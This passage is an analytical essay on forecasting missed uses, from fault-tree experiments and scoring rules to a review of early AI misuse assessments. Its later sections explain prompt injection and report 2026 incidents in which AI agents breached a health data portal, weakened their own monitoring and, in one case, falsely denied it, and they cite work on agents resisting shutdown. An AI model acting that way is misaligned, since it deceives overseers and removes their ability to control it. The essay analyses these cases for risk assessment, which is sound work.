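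Philosophers have criticised Kauffman on other grounds. Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, used Charles Peirce's philosophy of continuity to examine an earlier version of the claim that nobody can fully describe some sets of possibilities in advance, and concluded that the arguments for it fail. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, accepts Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument but objects to their implications, such as the view that wholes can cause their parts to exist. This objection could be correct even if new uses are no easier to foresee.

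### The car that would not start

People also overlook possibilities they know well. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on why cars fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it in detail.

Researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six branches for specific types of problem: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most of these were divided into specific causes, such as lights left on or a faulty spark plug. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch.

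Two other groups saw shorter trees, one without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, and the other without those for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. Every group read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree included a catch-all branch.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of the delays to the starting, ignition and mischief branches and 7.8% to the catch-all. Students who saw the tree without those three branches would have attributed about 46.8% to the catch-all if they had fully allowed for the missing causes, but they attributed only 14.0%. The catch-all therefore gained only 6.2 of the 39 percentage points, or about 16%.

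The rest of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9% and other engine problems' from 7.6% to 11.6%. Each rose by 50% to 65%, as if the students had divided most of the missing share among the named branches in proportion to their size.

The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The table compares the groups that saw the shorter trees.

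| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other" | Share needed to match the full tree | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people to what was missing from the tree. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the catch-all and students given the same tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so chance could explain some of the difference. Either way, professional mechanics moved less than half of what they should have.

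The results show that people's estimates depended heavily on which causes someone else had chosen to name. The experiment did not test whether those estimates were accurate, because the researchers compared the groups with one another and not with car repair records. The full tree may have led people to exaggerate the causes it named.

A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. An analyst who lists four ways to misuse a new product may similarly underestimate both the misuse missing from the list and the total amount of misuse.

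### Why people neglect the catch-all

Slovic and colleagues explained the result by availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The phrase "all other problems" doesn't bring a specific problem to mind the way "spark plug" does. They found a similar pattern in the geographer Robert Kates's work on flood plain residents, who seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the worst that could happen. Kates attributed this to their inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

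There are at least two other possible explanations. People may be unsure where a cause belongs. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count a faulty spark plug as an engine problem, which would make the catch-all smaller even though the person forgot nothing. People may also reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the most important causes, in which case a small catch-all would reflect trust in the designer.

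Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, asked people to generate causes, and separately observed how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made the problem worse when the tree's designers could not remove that ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the neglect, even though people had clear ideas of what a credible tree should contain.

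If availability is the main reason for this neglect, thinking of more causes should improve estimates. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo gave fault trees to managers in the hospitality industry. The managers also neglected the catch-all, but their estimates improved when they thought of more causes themselves.

Generating more causes doesn't always help. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to the catch-all for unlisted causes than those who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. In further experiments, this happened to people who knew relatively little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they remembered, not on how easily they remembered them.

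This may explain why the hospitality managers improved, since they knew their industry well. A company looking for unexpected uses for a product might therefore do better to ask experienced customers for a long list than to ask a random group of employees. The employees might think of three uses, struggle to find a fourth and wrongly conclude that there aren't many more. But in the same research, people who knew more about the subject still allowed too little for the missing branches, although they were more accurate than others.

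Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with forecasts of new uses, which are probably harder. A student who overlooks ignition trouble has heard of it and can recall it with a little prompting. A forecaster trying to think of uses for the phonograph in 1878 could remember concerts but not recorded music.

### What a forecasting tournament rewards

Tournaments can make forecasters more careful about the probabilities they give, but they offer little reason to look for missing possibilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

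$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecaster's probability of "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organisers average the scores over all the questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who is always certain and wrong gets 1.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

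The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best strategy is to set $p$ equal to $q$. But this applies only to events the organisers ask about.

Suppose somebody had run a tournament on the telephone in 1880. Its four questions are all about business, such as whether merchants will send fewer telegrams. Two of the events happen and two don't. Anna gives 90% and 80% to those that happen and 20% and 10% to those that don't. Ben gives 80% and 70% to the first pair and 30% and 20% to the second. Their scores are

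$$\text{Anna: } \frac{0.01+0.04+0.04+0.01}{4} = 0.025$$

$$\text{Ben: } \frac{0.04+0.09+0.09+0.04}{4} = 0.065$$

Anna won. Ben also told the organisers that people would use the telephone mainly to chat with friends and relatives, but this did not affect his score.

Suppose the organisers had included a fifth question, on whether chatting would become a major use. Anna, who thinks the idea silly, says 5%, and Ben says 70%. Chatting does become a major use, which adds 0.9025 to Anna's total and 0.09 to Ben's. Anna's average rises to about 0.20 and Ben's to 0.07, so Ben wins easily, even though both forecasters know only what they knew before and the only change is the added question.

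Organisers can partly fix this by adding a catch-all answer. Suppose they ask in 1878 which use of the phonograph will be the most important in fifty years, and the options are dictation, recorded books, talking dolls and "other". A forecast's score is the sum of its squared errors across the four options, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. If the answer turns out to be music, which falls under "other", a forecaster who gave the options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% scores about 1.34, while one who gave them 40%, 15%, 5% and 40% scores about 0.55.

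This penalises people who neglect the catch-all, and could teach them to take it more seriously. But a forecaster who put 40% on "other" out of general caution gets the same score as one who gave it the same 40% after working out that people would buy recordings of brass bands. The second forecaster's reasoning would have been far more useful to a phonograph company, but the tournament cannot reward it.

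An organiser could also give prizes for suggesting questions that turn out to matter. Entrants would have to wait years for their prizes, and whoever decided which questions had mattered would face the same problems of hindsight and level of detail as anyone who grades old forecasts.

### Which causes produce which misses?

Popper's and Kauffman's arguments can explain why forecasters omit a use, but not why they list one and misjudge its importance. Roberts listed network mail and Edison listed recorded music, so neither man went wrong because the use was impossible to imagine. Both seem to have judged the use by how well it served the purpose they already had in mind, which was sharing computers for Roberts and dictation for Edison.

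Availability can produce both kinds of miss. In the car experiment, it made people forget causes that a list left out. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 listed causes. They didn't have to think of causes themselves, and they usually knew which were the most and least common, but they still made some serious mistakes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many.

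The errors resembled the biases in newspaper coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may respond to what the public already cares about, so the coverage may not have caused the errors. But a forecaster who learns about a technology mainly from news reports could easily give too much weight to its dramatic uses.

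Adding a use to a list can also make people overrate it. In the 1970s, some leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk that new organisms might escape and contaminate people. They soon regretted it. Scarier scenarios got more publicity, and people debating the risks often forgot that they were hypothetical. Someone who adds missing entries to a forecast may therefore give them the wrong weight, and still has to judge how likely each one is.

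Tournaments can improve that judgement, but they help much less with omissions, even simple ones. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which made floods rarer but also made people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage rose. Engineers could have foreseen this without any new science, but a tournament with questions only about how often the river would flood would have given them no reason to think about it.

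## Which uses of AI did early threat assessments foresee, and which did they miss?

Between 2018 and 2021, AI researchers published several detailed assessments of how people might misuse AI or come to harm through it. They foresaw most of the broad kinds of misuse that followed, including fraud, hacking and propaganda, but they often misjudged which would matter most. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prepared mainly for political disinformation and then caught people using its models to advertise dubious medical products. Researchers also treated fake videos mainly as a threat to public trust, while most people making them were making pornography. Clear omissions are rarer, and some gaps exist because researchers deliberately limited what an assessment covered.

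### Nineteen kinds of attack

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI against other people. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and technology organisations. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their scenarios cover the period to about February 2023. They described 19 kinds of attack: eight on computer systems, five physical and six political. They illustrated some of these with short stories. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot and sends it into a ministry, where it works alongside the ministry's own robots until it detects the finance minister and the bomb explodes.

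Many of the 19 are existing crimes that would take less work with AI. In 2018 a fraudster could send millions of crude emails or a few convincing ones, because each convincing email required research into the victim. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if software did this research, more people would attempt such frauds, each could attempt more of them, and they would target people who had not been worth the effort before. This is a displacement forecast because it starts from work that criminals already did, but Brundage and colleagues also used it to ask who else would take up the crime.

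"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report that looked five years ahead, forecast fraud well. It predicted that chatbots would win people's trust in long conversations, and perhaps eventually pass for another person in a video chat. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of colleagues, CNN reported that May. This was about a year after the period the report covered, but a finance department that believed the forecast could have started confirming large payments through a second channel.

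Brundage and colleagues listed automated hacking in 2018, but it took longer to appear on a large scale. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI at the time, although 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In November 2025, more than seven years after the list, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

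Brundage and colleagues also warned that people would "undoubtedly" invent malicious uses that they had not foreseen. They did not estimate how much misuse would fall into this catch-all category, so a security manager could not use the warning to decide whether to spend a tenth of the budget on the unexpected or half of it.

### GPT-2 and the fear of propaganda

A year later, OpenAI used its own list of possible misuses to decide how to release GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Because of these concerns, OpenAI at first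 released only a small version of GPT-2, and it published the largest one nine months later.

OpenAI listed spam alongside fake news as a possible misuse of GPT-2, but put more research into propaganda. By August 2019 it had recruited four outside partners. Cornell University studied whether people would believe AI-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. None of the four focused mainly on commercial spam or fraud. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show.

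Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had monitored online forums where people planned abuse and disinformation. By November 2019, some users had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but none seemed to be writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled people posed a less immediate threat than they had thought. They said somebody would eventually have reason to offer a public service for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse, but they couldn't predict when. OpenAI itself opened such a service in June 2020, though it reviewed customers' planned uses.

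The February announcement also left out a beneficial use, programming, although it mentioned writing assistants, dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. By July a product called Deep TabNine was using GPT-2 to complete programmers' code, and programming has since become one of the main uses of language models. Within a few months of the announcement, Solaiman and colleagues put code completion first in their table of uses, but by then they could see people doing it and did not need to forecast it.

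### What people did with GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, contains a longer list of possible misuses. It covers misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and government procedures, and the false stories that fraudsters use to extract information. OpenAI's researchers remarked that misuse is hard to anticipate because people often use a model for purposes its makers never intended. They proposed judging each risk by its likelihood and impact, as security analysts do, which is a sensible way to avoid giving a risk too much or too little weight. But they did not publish a ranking of the misuses they listed. They had seen no successful misuse by people with low or moderate skills since GPT-2's release, and judged that the threat from this group was "not immediate".

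Other experts were unsure which threats to prioritize. At an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, participants discussed how to describe the threats it posed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) lists among their open questions whether to worry more about low-grade spam from people seeking profit or disinformation from governments.

By then OpenAI had some customers who could help to answer it. In June 2020 the company had begun to offer GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI started with a small group of users, reviewed their plans and limited how much text they could generate. It designed its rules and detection methods mainly for the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model for programming.

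OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that ranged far beyond disinformation. Its two examples were spam that promoted dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies. In its early risk assessments, OpenAI had focused less on these uses than on influence operations, which are organised and often secret attempts to sway public opinion.

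OpenAI distinguished misuses it had not anticipated from those it had anticipated but had not expected to be so common, but it did not say which of its examples were which. Spam belongs to the second group, since earlier documents had listed it in 2019 and 2020. Nobody seems to have mentioned spam for medical products in particular, but a company preparing for spam would have taken much the same precautions whatever the spam advertised. OpenAI had also intended its rate limits partly to curb spam.

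The racist role play is harder to classify, because early assessments foresaw the harmful text but probably not this use of it. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) had warned that extremists could give the model a few examples of their writing and get convincing propaganda in bulk. Solaiman and colleagues had cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users provoked into posting offensive remarks. Both warnings were about text that other people would read. Someone who acts out a racist fantasy with a model may never publish it, in which case an analyst searching social media for propaganda would not find it.

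OpenAI may also have been less prepared for such text because it wrongly predicted its own plans for GPT-3. It at first thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product, so it removed less toxic material from the training data than it otherwise might have.

The focus on disinformation also led OpenAI to limit the length of the texts that GPT-3 could produce, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study of longer texts, OpenAI found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. This finding covers rule-breaking in general, so it doesn't rule out an effect on long propaganda. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, could be the greater danger. Like the telephone companies that modelled their product on the telegraph, it had pictured the new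 technology doing an existing job, in this case a propagandist's.

The review is valuable because OpenAI was describing its own errors, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much more common spam was than disinformation. Spammers may also be easier to catch, because they send large amounts of similar text, while a competent intelligence agency tries to stay hidden. And OpenAI's precautions could have led some propagandists to use other tools.

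In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five influence operations in three months, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It said that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using its models. OpenAI had been right to list this use, but the effects it had found by then were small compared with the attention the danger had received.

### A list of 21 risks

The most systematic of the early lists is in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It describes 21 risks in six groups. It marked 11 of them as "observed", including stereotyping, leaks of private data and false information. The other 10 were forecasts, marked "anticipated", which meant that someone still had to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances.

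The forecasts included all four malicious uses on the list: disinformation, fraud and manipulation, help with writing harmful code, and surveillance or censorship. Some of this misuse was probably already happening when the forecasts were made. Weidinger and colleagues published in December 2021, and three months later OpenAI described misuse it had found over the previous two years. Outsiders could not see those records, so outside forecasters' scores partly reflected what companies had made public.

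All four malicious uses have now occurred. The influence operations of 2024 and the spying campaign of 2025 are examples of two of them, and criminals use language models to write fraudulent messages. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning users, probably in China, who had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring protests through social media. But these correct forecasts are weak evidence of skill, because Weidinger and colleagues gave no dates or probabilities, and people were almost certain to use a new writing tool for fraud.

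Early assessments foresaw that students might use AI to cheat, but gave the possibility little attention. Weidinger and colleagues gave it one sentence in their discussion of fraud, noting that people might present a model's writing as their own to cheat in an exam. The GPT-3 paper had given it a few words. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey, 26% of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork, twice the share of the year before. Much of that use was legitimate, but teachers had to reconsider what homework could test. Schools could have prepared in 2021 if they had known that cheating would matter more than most of the other listed uses.

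Weidinger and colleagues said they had not covered models that handle images, dangers that depended on abilities several years away, or risks specific to particular applications. They also expected to have missed some risks that would become visible only with time.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes appeared while Brundage and colleagues were writing their report, so no forecast was needed. In late 2017, Reddit users began to share pornographic videos into which they had inserted other people's faces. Brundage and colleagues described these videos in a paragraph on the role of media platforms, as an early sign that people might soon be unable to trust what they saw. The related attack among the 19 in their report was a fabricated video of a head of state making inflammatory remarks. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI likewise mentioned deepfakes as a reason for more scepticism about images.

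A sexual deepfake can do harm even if nobody believes it is real. Brundage and colleagues noted that the early videos appeared in forums that clearly labelled them as fictitious. People who know a video is fake can still use it to humiliate or harass the woman whose face appears in it, so software that detects fakes does not help her much.

The sexual use also remained by far the most common for some time. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. The pornographic videos showed only women. The United States did not make it a federal crime to publish such images until 2025.

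Brundage and colleagues gave this abuse too little weight, and they seem to have done so because they looked at it mainly for what it implied about politics. A lack of imagination can't explain the mistake, because the abuse was already in the news. Their focus on security can't fully explain it either, because their definition of malicious use included attacks on the security of individuals.

### Instructions hidden in text

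A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, so a model asked to summarise a web page may carry out a command that the page's author has hidden there. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack "prompt injection" in September 2022. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that strangers could use it against programs that read web pages or email. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, put it first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

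None of Weidinger and colleagues' 21 entries describes this attack. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues came closer, warning that changing a few dots in the image of a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread the sign. In both cases, the attacker controls something the system perceives without controlling the system itself. But Brundage and colleagues expected such a system to mistake one object for another rather than follow an outsider's instructions.

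In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned of "malicious prompts" and advised the makers of future products to design for hostile users. An engineer who followed that advice would have guarded against the person typing but still trusted the emails and web pages the model read. These assessments therefore missed attacks hidden in those sources, if a warning counts only when someone could have acted on it.

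Prompt injection did not depend on a scientific discovery. Since the 1990s, security engineers had dealt with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command, and Willison named the new attack after it. Somebody could have made the comparison in 2019, but there was little reason to. GPT-2 mostly wrote text for the person who supplied the prompt, so a hidden command could achieve very little. The attack became useful to criminals only when companies let models read strangers' messages and then send replies, open files or spend money.

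### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Warnings about emotional reliance on chatbots are much older. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an account of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but asked him to leave the room while she used it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that even brief use of such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

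Weidinger and colleagues came close to describing how people later used chatbots. In one invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. They expected people to confide in chatbots because people would not fear being judged, and they mentioned companionship products and addictive applications. They also reported that when doctors tested a medical chatbot built on GPT-3, it said an imaginary patient should commit suicide. They noted that bad advice could do more harm when the user trusted the assistant giving it.

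But they classified reliance as an "anticipated" risk and wrote that there was little research on it. The psychological harm they named in that entry was users' disappointment when they try a chatbot for something it can't do. A psychologist could have started a study based on this warning, but a company would have had no reason to make testing for reliance a priority.

OpenAI found signs of the problem before it became a scandal. The *GPT-4o System Card*, its August 2024 safety report on the model then behind ChatGPT, listed emotional reliance among the possible risks. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as telling it that this was their last day together.

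On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had done well in its standard tests and that users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

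OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. The company knew about the use but gave it too little weight. Its tests also measured the model but not how users' habits were changing.

Small percentages may have made emotional use of chatbots look unimportant. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is at least 1.2 million people. A test with a thousand typical users would have found one or two such people.

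According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The allegations are unproven, but they include the delusions that Weizenbaum described in 1976.

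### A law organised by intended purpose

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, relied on a forecast of how AI would be used. It sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designed and described them. The draft classed software for ranking job applicants as "high-risk" and set strict requirements for it, but set almost none for spam filters. The Commission could add high-risk uses later, but only within eight areas that the draft already named, such as employment, education and policing.

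GPT-3 did not fit this scheme because OpenAI had not built it for a particular use. Customers could use it to rank job applicants, write poems or answer complaints. Under the draft, a company that turned it into a recruitment tool would have carried most of the legal duties, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. The draft required providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse only for systems that were already classified as high-risk.

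The draft also treated chatbots and deepfakes mainly as problems of deception. It required that people be told when they were talking to a machine or looking at an artificial image. That rule would not have helped someone who depended on ChatGPT despite knowing it was a machine, or a woman depicted in a pornographic deepfake that was labeled as artificial.

EU legislators noticed a year before ChatGPT's release that their draft AI Act did not address general-purpose systems, though people often say ChatGPT took them by surprise. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations between national governments, proposed text stating that the law did not cover such systems in themselves. By December 2022 the governments instead wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to them. The final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires providers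 to document their models and give information to companies that build on them.

Developers of the largest models have further duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, whatever people use it for. This is one way to regulate uses that nobody has listed, though the amount of training calculation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

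### OpenAI's agent incidents

The lists of misuse assumed that a person would choose the harmful purpose, which does not fit the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. These involve agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, such as running code or visiting websites. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026). In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

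ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The 2018 list included hacking, but only by attackers using AI. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left unintended harm to AI safety, a separate field whose researchers had already described the problem in general terms. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued that an agent built to pursue a goal may have an incentive to resist correction or shutdown, because either could prevent it from reaching the goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed agents that cause damage unrelated to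 their task or exploit flaws in how their designers score them.

These warnings did not include an agent that reads an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken its own monitoring. But they were specific enough that a company could have acted on them by putting the monitoring system out of its agents' reach. The incidents therefore fit known categories of failure, and would represent a new category of use only if it turns out that somebody wanted the agents to behave this way.

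### Which misses were omissions?

None of these researchers gave probabilities, so one has to infer their priorities from what they emphasised and where they put their effort.

| Use or failure | First warning | Importance given | Outcome | Type of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fraud by chatbot or video | 2018 | High | $25 million fraud by video call in 2024 | None, though about a year late |
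| Automated hacking | 2018 | High | Large spying campaign in 2025 | None, though late |
| Political disinformation | 2018 | Very high | Five operations stopped in early 2024, with little effect | Probable misweighting (too high) |
| Commercial spam | 2019 | Listed, but little studied | Among the misuses OpenAI found by 2022 | Misweighting |
| Help with programming | July 2019, when already in use | Absent from the February 2019 list | A main use of language models | Brief omission |
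| Student cheating | 2020 | A few words | Widespread use for schoolwork by 2024 | Misweighting |
| Racist role play | None found | None | Among the misuses OpenAI found by 2022 | Probable omission |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2017, when already in use | Treated as a sign of falling trust in video | 96% of the deepfake videos counted in 2019 | Misweighting |
| Instructions hidden in text | 2022 | Absent from the early lists | First on a 2025 list of security risks | Omission |
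| Emotional reliance on chatbots | 1976 | Listed in 2021, but not ranked | Over a million users a week in 2025, lawsuits in 2026 | Misweighting |
| General-purpose models in EU law | 2021 | Absent from the first draft | Separate rules in 2024 | Omission, corrected before the law passed |
| Agents that weaken their own monitoring | 2015 | Outside the scope of the misuse lists | Disclosed in 2026 | None, but covered elsewhere |

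The judgement on political disinformation could still change, since its effects are hard to measure and the models have improved greatly since 2024. The judgement on deepfakes is more certain because Ajder and colleagues could count the videos.

Other gaps came from limits of scope, not from overlooking a use or misjudging its importance. Weidinger and colleagues excluded images from their 2021 list, and Brundage and colleagues excluded accidents from theirs. Each decision was reasonable for a single document. But a company that relied only on the 2021 list would have found nothing about sexual deepfakes, and would have had to know that another list existed.

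## Do lists of AI risks match the record of incidents?

Researchers have begun to compare whole lists of AI risks with incident records, which avoids having to choose which warnings to examine. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the lists and the records emphasise different risks. For example, malicious use is much more common in the records than in developers' warnings. The studies offer far less evidence about risks that nobody listed, because the researchers mostly sorted incidents into existing categories.

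### What developers and researchers warn about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers name, the risks that researchers name and the harms reported in the news. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The researchers' risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors compile from media reports.

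Rao and colleagues used the same seven categories for everything. People had already sorted the repository's risks, and the language model GPT-4o sorted the rest. In a test on the repository, GPT-4o chose the same category as the human coders 83% of the time.

| Category | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
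| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |

The other two categories, technical failures and biased or toxic output, made up 51% of incidents and about 81% of developers' risks.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strongest that developers overlook malicious use, which is more than five times as common among incidents as in their warnings. Researchers came fairly close on malicious use but gave misinformation only half the share it has among incidents.

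These shares are a rough guide to what people consider important. A researcher who divides environmental harm into five entries and covers fraud in one isn't predicting five times as much environmental harm as fraud. Among developers, about 85% of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk had nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the default template unfilled. Many of the others repeated one another, and the comparison counted every copy, so the developers' shares partly reflect how often warnings were copied.

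Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underrate misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, since Brundage and colleagues forecast AI-assisted fraud in 2018, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents. The vagueness of the listed risks may matter more. One developer's entry for a model that makes videos was "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that realistic faces could lead to many different harms, and that the entry doesn't help anyone prevent them. It also fails the first section's test, because nobody could have acted on it.

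Overreliance's share of researchers' attention was more than three times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this attention forward-looking, because slow, systemic harms take longer to appear and are less likely to reach the news. Later evidence supports this view. Overreliance accounted for two per cent of the 869 incidents, or about 17, while OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of those people may not have been harmed, but the number of reported incidents is still a poor measure of the problem.

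The study also doesn't test forecasting. Many of the incidents happened before researchers published the risks, so some of the researchers could have read about the incidents first.

### Who generative AI harms

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined a narrower set of 499 incidents, all involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers read reports of each incident and recorded up to two kinds of harm, who suffered them, and every failure that had contributed.

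Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%), more than any other cause. In another 80, someone used AI where others expected human work, for example to cheat in a course. False statements by a model contributed to 56 incidents.

Most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system and involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a deepfake's victim is usually someone other than its maker, but the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

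Li and colleagues also had a category for "unanticipated use", in which a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system. They applied it to only six incidents, or about 1%. This doesn't show that developers had foreseen the other 99%. News reports about fraud describe the victim and the money but rarely mention what the developer had considered before releasing the model, so an unforeseen fraud would probably count only as malicious use.

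### What incident records leave out

Incident records favour sudden events. AIAAIC, one of the two databases Li and colleagues used, defines an incident as sudden, so a gradual loss of skill or a growing dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to get an entry. Li and colleagues expect journalists to over-report deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand. Students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it, and companies seldom have to publish the problems they find in testing.

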